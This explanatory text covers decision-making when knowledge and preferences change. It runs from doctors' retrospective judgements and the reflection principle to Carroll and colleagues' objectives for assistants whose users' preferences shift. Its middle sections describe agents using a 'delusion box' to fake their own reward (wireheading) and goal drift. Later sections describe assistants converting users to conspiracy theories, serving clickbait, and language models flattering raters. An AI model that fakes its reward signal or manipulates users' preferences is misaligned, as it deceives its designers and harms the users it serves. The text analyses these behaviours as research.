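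Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can rightly change the relative likelihoods of old possibilities. In their example, someone sees their partner enter a close friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, because friends planning a party would also have a reason for secrecy. A defender of the rule could reply that the odds should stay fixed only between an affair and a friendly visit with no party behind it. The agent then can't apply the rule until they have decided which old possibilities should keep their relative odds, as in Mahtani's example.

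Schipper raises the related worry that an agent has no clear reason to keep trusting relative likelihoods based on a list of possibilities that turned out to be incomplete. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that makes two possibilities equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes the first twice as likely as the second. It acts on whichever prior it trusts most. After a discovery, there may be ten ways to extend the first prior, each with 9% of the agent's confidence, and only one way to extend the second, with 10%. The agent then acts on the second prior, so its odds change from even to 2 to 1. An agent that averaged over the priors instead of picking one would keep its original odds.

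Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the rule to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities. None of these versions restores the agreement between the initial expected total and the average retrospective total. The proof of that agreement averages over every knowledge state the agent might reach, weighted by its initial probability, but the doctor's possible knowledge states did not include being aware of delayed harm. As Schipper points out, an agent gives no probability to an event it is unaware of, not even zero. If it gave the event zero probability, it would bet everything against it, but it can't consider a bet on an event it is unaware of.

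When the doctor foresees possible bad news, the chance of hearing it already lowers the first score, and hearing nothing raises the score slightly. Neither adjustment happens when the discovery is unforeseen, so the score stays at 5 if the doctor never reads about delayed harm and falls to 0 if the doctor does. Someone who knew about the harm could predict that the doctor's average score would fall, but the doctor could not. A planner has the same problem as a stepwise maximiser, and its policy contains no instruction for what to do after the discovery.

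An agent can prepare to some extent by reserving probability for "something I haven't thought of". In one of Schipper's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn and gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4, and any new colour 1/4. When it draws a green ball, it keeps its probabilities for red and blue and divides the remaining 1/4 between green and colours it hasn't seen. The doctor could do the same, but would also have to guess how good or bad the unknown effects would be. With 10% reserved for effects worth −10 on average, the new drug's score is 3.5, and the doctor would have chosen the standard drug from the start. If those effects average 0 instead, the score is 4.5, and the doctor would have chosen the new drug.

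## Should the final knowledge state have the last word?

The doctor who read about delayed harm cut the new drug's score from 5 to 0, and the forgetful planner that had collected 12 put its total at 21. Both revised an earlier estimate, but only the doctor's revision was an improvement. The retrospective total does not distinguish between these revisions, because it is calculated entirely from the agent's final state, including its beliefs about how probable the facts are and its standard of reward. An agent can have good reasons to trust its later view of the facts without having any reason to trust its later standard of reward.

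### More evidence, better estimates

Before anyone tries well B, the agent values a draw at 5 and is sure to be wrong by 5, because the draw will give 10 or 0. After one draw, its estimate is exact. More generally, if an agent forgets nothing and learns by conditioning, it should expect its final estimate of any quantity $X$ to be at least as accurate as its present one:

$$E\big[(X - E[X \mid K_{\text{end}}])^2\big] \;\le\; E\big[(X - E[X \mid K_t])^2\big]$$

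This holds because a conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error of any estimate the agent could form from the same knowledge. At the end, the agent could still repeat its old estimate, so its final estimate can't be worse on average.

Van Fraassen's reflection principle (1984), which Armstrong's condition on learned standards resembles, turns this kind of trust into a rule. If $P_t$ stands for its probabilities now and $P_{\text{later}}$ for its later ones, then for any claim $A$,

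$$P_t\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = p\big) = p$$

Someone who knows that tomorrow's test will leave them 80% sure of a diagnosis should be 80% sure today. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who breaks this rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

The rule is a bad guide for anyone who expects to think badly. David Christensen described a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it knows they will soon be almost certain they can fly, but that is no reason to believe it now. The rule also fails when people expect to forget. Most people can predict that in a year they won't be sure what they ate tonight, but this gives them no reason to doubt it tonight.

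In 2009 R. A. Briggs showed that an agent should follow the rule only if it is certain that it will update by conditioning and that the evidence it conditions on will be true. In that case, given a few idealising assumptions, the rule follows from the laws of probability. Briggs also gave a corrected version for agents that lack this certainty, which adjusts the later probability for the distortion the agent expects.

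Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being right, and expects to see evidence that will move this to 90% or 10%. But there is a 20% chance that its reasoning will go wrong and leave it at 90% whether or not the plan is right. The agent has a 60% chance of ending at 90%, and a 46% chance of ending there with a plan that is right. It should therefore treat a later 90% as about 77% (46/60). A later 10% needs no correction, because faulty reasoning never leads to it.

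### Deciding as if one knew everything

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that people should, where possible, decide as they would with full information. If someone can work out that one option would look best to them whatever the facts turned out to be, they should choose it even without knowing the facts.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued against the idea that a policy must be better if it improves everyone's prospects. Suppose a health service can either give two people 5 years of healthy life each, or let a coin toss decide which of them gets 9 years and which gets 2. The coin toss offers each person better prospects, with an average of 5.5 years. But someone who gives enough priority to whoever is worse off would prefer the equal policy once they knew how the coin had landed, whichever way it landed. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, they should also prefer it before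 the toss.

For an agent that only wants the highest expected total, the principle is safe to follow but adds little. An option that is best in every possible case also has the highest expected total, so the principle rules out buying a permit for well B and never using it. It doesn't settle the choice between the original wells, because an agent with full information would choose B if B is full and A if B is dry.

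The principle should still allow options that full information would never favour. Derek Parfit discussed a case, adapted from Donald Regan, in which ten miners are in one of two shafts and floodwater is rising. The rescuers think the two shafts equally likely. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners survive, but if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads out and only one miner drowns. Leaving both shafts open therefore saves nine, while blocking one saves five on average. Rescuers who knew where the miners were would never leave both open. So the real rescuers can be certain, before they act, that they will later learn of a better choice, and they should still leave both shafts open.

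People find it hard to keep this kind of criticism out of their judgements. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. The students knew everything the decision-maker had known. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as worse when the result was bad, although those who were asked said that results shouldn't count. Comparing policies by their expected retrospective totals avoids this bias, because the average covers both lucky and unlucky outcomes.

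### Scores the agent has faked

An agent can also get a high final score by interfering with its own evidence. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that runs any program the agent gives it. They ask which of four idealised agents would use it.

A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it starts using the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above $1/(2 - \bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

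A goal-seeking agent recognises success by what it observes, and in the model each extra step halves the value of success. If the agent could use the box to fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to achieve the goal, even a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough to make faking worthwhile. An agent that wants to predict its observations uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and made-up observations don't help with that.

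The reward-seeking agent ends with a recorded reward of 1 for every step, so its retrospective total is as high as possible. Re-scoring those steps from the same record can't reveal that anything is wrong, because the record leaves out what the agent's designers wanted. Someone has to judge the agent by what they wanted to see the problem.

Goertzel had drawn a related distinction in a 2009 blog post. An agent can plan for a future that it will consider good when it gets there, or for one that it considers good now. Goertzel thought that typical reward-learning systems plan for their own later approval, which makes them prone to *wireheading*, or stimulating their reward signal directly instead of earning it. Many people don't plan this way. Goertzel asked people whether they would press a button that gave them overwhelming pleasure but did terrible harm to everyone else, and his daughter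 refused at once. (Goertzel's later claim about changing knowledge judges overall reward from the agent's final memory, which comes close to the standard that he criticised in 2009.)

In *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, Tyler (2009) replied that a system trained by rewards need not conclude that reward is its goal. If reward has always come from collecting gold, the system may decide that its purpose is to collect gold, and would then see wireheading as a way to fail. Designers could make sure of this by building in that belief with probability 1, so that no evidence could change it.

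Welch (2009), in *A Response to Ben Goertzel's blog post on Reinforcement Learning*, objected to both. He saw people as reward-learning systems whose behaviour depends on past rewards rather than forecasts of future reward. A well-trained dog rolls over on command even with a pile of treats beside it. People who refuse to press the button are likewise acting on their upbringing, because they have never experienced what the button offers. But Welch expected that a machine that fully understood how its rewards worked would eventually try the button and then be unable to stop.

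Tyler's remedy would protect a goal from corruption even if the goal were mistaken. His example is a machine with complete faith that its purpose is to eat fig pudding, a belief that no amount of intelligence would correct.

Keeping a goal fixed is also difficult in practice if a system can rewrite its own code. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, discusses "goal drift", in which repeated changes of this kind gradually and unintentionally alter the system's goals. Tomasik (2014) tentatively suggested that capable agents might refuse to fake their signals because doing so scores badly by their current beliefs and values. Yampolskiy acknowledged in a 2013 survey that many people held this view, but still classed the problem as unsolved for highly capable self-improving systems.

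### New tastes without new knowledge

A final judgement can be honest and well informed and still have no special authority. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her. If he does ask in middle age, but has learned nothing new about land or peasants, his regret shows that his values have changed and gives no evidence that he made a mistake.

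It is often hard to tell new knowledge from new tastes. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have imagined and also change what they want. If a new parent is glad of the choice, we can't tell from that alone whether they discovered that parenthood is good or became someone who likes it.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise. The person gives a weight $w_i$ to each past, present and future self, and chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of their utilities, $\sum_i w_i u_i$. Suppose the young nobleman values giving the land away at 10, and the older one values it at −8. If each self has a weight of 1/2, the gift is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so he makes it.

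The result depends on the weights and on the assumption that both selves' numbers are on the same scale. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds that if people choose new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. For example, the nobleman might always give 60% of the weight to whichever self is deciding. When he is young, the gift is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, so he makes it. When he is older, it is worth 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so he wants it back.

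### A model with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues study an AI assistant that acts for a person whose preferences can change, sometimes because of what the assistant does. They start with the standard model of sequential decisions and add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate events. At each step, the situation $s_t$, the state of mind $\theta_t$ and the action $x_t$ determine the probabilities of the next situation and state of mind. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same step can score differently under different states of mind.

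Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score of step $t$ according to state of mind $\theta$. For a run of $H$ steps, numbered from 0, an assistant could maximise the expected value of any of these:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)$ |
| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)$ |
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t)$ |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, separately at each step |

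Real-time reward corresponds to the running total and final reward to the retrospective total. An assistant that maximises myopic reward is a stepwise maximiser.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his original state of mind, he scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at 100. If the assistant then leaves him alone for one step, he goes back to his original views.

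| Over ten steps | Real-time | Final | Initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the theories | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always show them | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

An assistant that maximises total real-time reward accepts −100 at the first step because every later step brings 100, which is worthwhile if there are at least three steps. An assistant that maximises final reward does the same even for a single step, because by the end Bob approves of what happened. The stepwise maximiser compares 10 with −100 and leaves Bob alone. It gets 900 less than the planner when each is judged by the final standard it produces, but 1,100 more when both are judged by the standard Bob started with.

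Optimising for Bob's initial reward protects him here only because he didn't start out as a believer. If he had, the assistant would keep him believing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

The numbers in Bob's case also fit Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She scores a nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, scores nudges at 100, and wishes she had been nudged all along. Many people would side with the later Diana but the earlier Bob. A formula that uses only the rewards and the probabilities has to treat the two cases the same way, so it can't favour the later standard for Diana and the earlier one for Bob. Deciding which change of mind is legitimate requires something outside the model.

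### When the later view is the better one

The clickbait example favours the later view. A misleading headline pleases a reader at the time but destroys their trust. Suppose a trusting reader scores a good article at 5 and clickbait at 8. After one piece of clickbait, the reader permanently loses that trust and scores good articles at 2 and clickbait at 1.

| Over ten articles | Real-time | Final | Initial |
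|---|---|---|---|
| Good articles only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Clickbait once, then good articles | 26 | 19 | 53 |
| Nine good articles, then clickbait | 53 | 19 | 53 |
| Clickbait only | 17 | 10 | 80 |

The stepwise maximiser serves clickbait at once because it gives an immediate reward of 8 rather than 5. After that, the maximiser gets only 2 per article, for a real-time total of 26. Maximising total real-time reward postpones the clickbait to the last step, when losing trust can't reduce any later reward. Maximising initial reward leads to clickbait at every step, because the assistant keeps scoring it as a trusting reader would. Only maximising final reward leads to ten good articles.

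Even that result depends on how easily the reader's trust is restored. If one good article were enough, the assistant could serve nine pieces of clickbait and then one good article. The reader would end up trusting, and the whole run would be worth 77 by that standard.

Changing how far ahead the assistant looks doesn't solve the problem in general. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon also gives a system more time to gain reward from changing people. Carroll and colleagues consider deterministic cases with two states of mind and a change that can't be undone. They prove that if the change yields a higher long-run average reward than any policy without it, an assistant that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once the horizon is long enough.

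It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A video site might recommend whatever has the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. Each recommendation is a one-step choice, but the prediction covers later steps. If the site keeps retraining its predictions on the results and the predictions become accurate enough, its choices converge on those of a long-horizon planner.

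### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, one of which is to maximise initial reward. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant with this objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although every step is then worth −10 to him. So an objective based on one fixed standard can still lead the person away from that standard.

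The other example concerns real-time reward. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone in both states, but gives both options higher scores after being influenced. Over ten steps, the assistant therefore influences the person nine times and collects 185, compared with 50 for always leaving them alone. It acts against the person's preference in both states because it adds their scores from before and after the influence as if they were on the same scale.

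| Objective | How it scores a step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's standard at that step | Rewards changing people into easier ones to please |
| Final | By their standard at the end | Gives earlier objections no weight, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial | By their standard at the start | Locks people in, and can make them miserable later |
| Natural shifts | By the standards they would have had without the assistant | Can't help them improve on those standards, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
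| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the assistant must not alter how their standards develop | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic | By their present standard, ignoring later steps | Still serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged | By one standard that the designer has chosen | Someone has to choose it, and it can have the same effect as initial reward on Derek |
| Unanimity | By every standard the person could come to have | Often allows nothing except inaction |

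A designer can't get feedback from an omniscient version of Bob. This is a problem for using the privileged objective with the standard of a fully informed, impartial and clear-headed version of him, because the "ideal observer" of this kind that Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 is omniscient.

Several of these objectives resemble methods that companies already use. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time. They compare final reward to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because raters judge a response after reading it. Training can then reward the model for winning the rater over, which may help explain why such models flatter people. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as treating each word of a response as a step that could change the rater's mind.

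### Requiring every self to agree

The unanimity objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, by every standard the person could come to have, its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing:

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(t)\Big] \;\ge\; E_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(t)\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

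The assistant picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats by one standard without doing worse by another. The scores of different selves can be on different scales, because the test never adds them together or compares one self's scores with another's.

It permits influence when the selves agree enough. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each self Taylor might become would favour its own career, but both of them and the undecided Taylor think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. In later work, Pettigrew suggests a similar test for nudges, that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose a less strict test, which manipulation can pass, because they ask only whether people think themselves better off afterwards.

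The drawback is that any self the person could become has a veto. The test stops the assistant from converting Bob, but also from nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects. One reachable self with extreme views could block a change that every other self would welcome. The other seven objectives avoid such vetoes, but each can lead to a policy that some self ranks below having no assistant.

The test also depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a news feed, that could mean showing articles in order of publication, showing a random selection, or having no feed. A policy might pass against one of these and fail against another.
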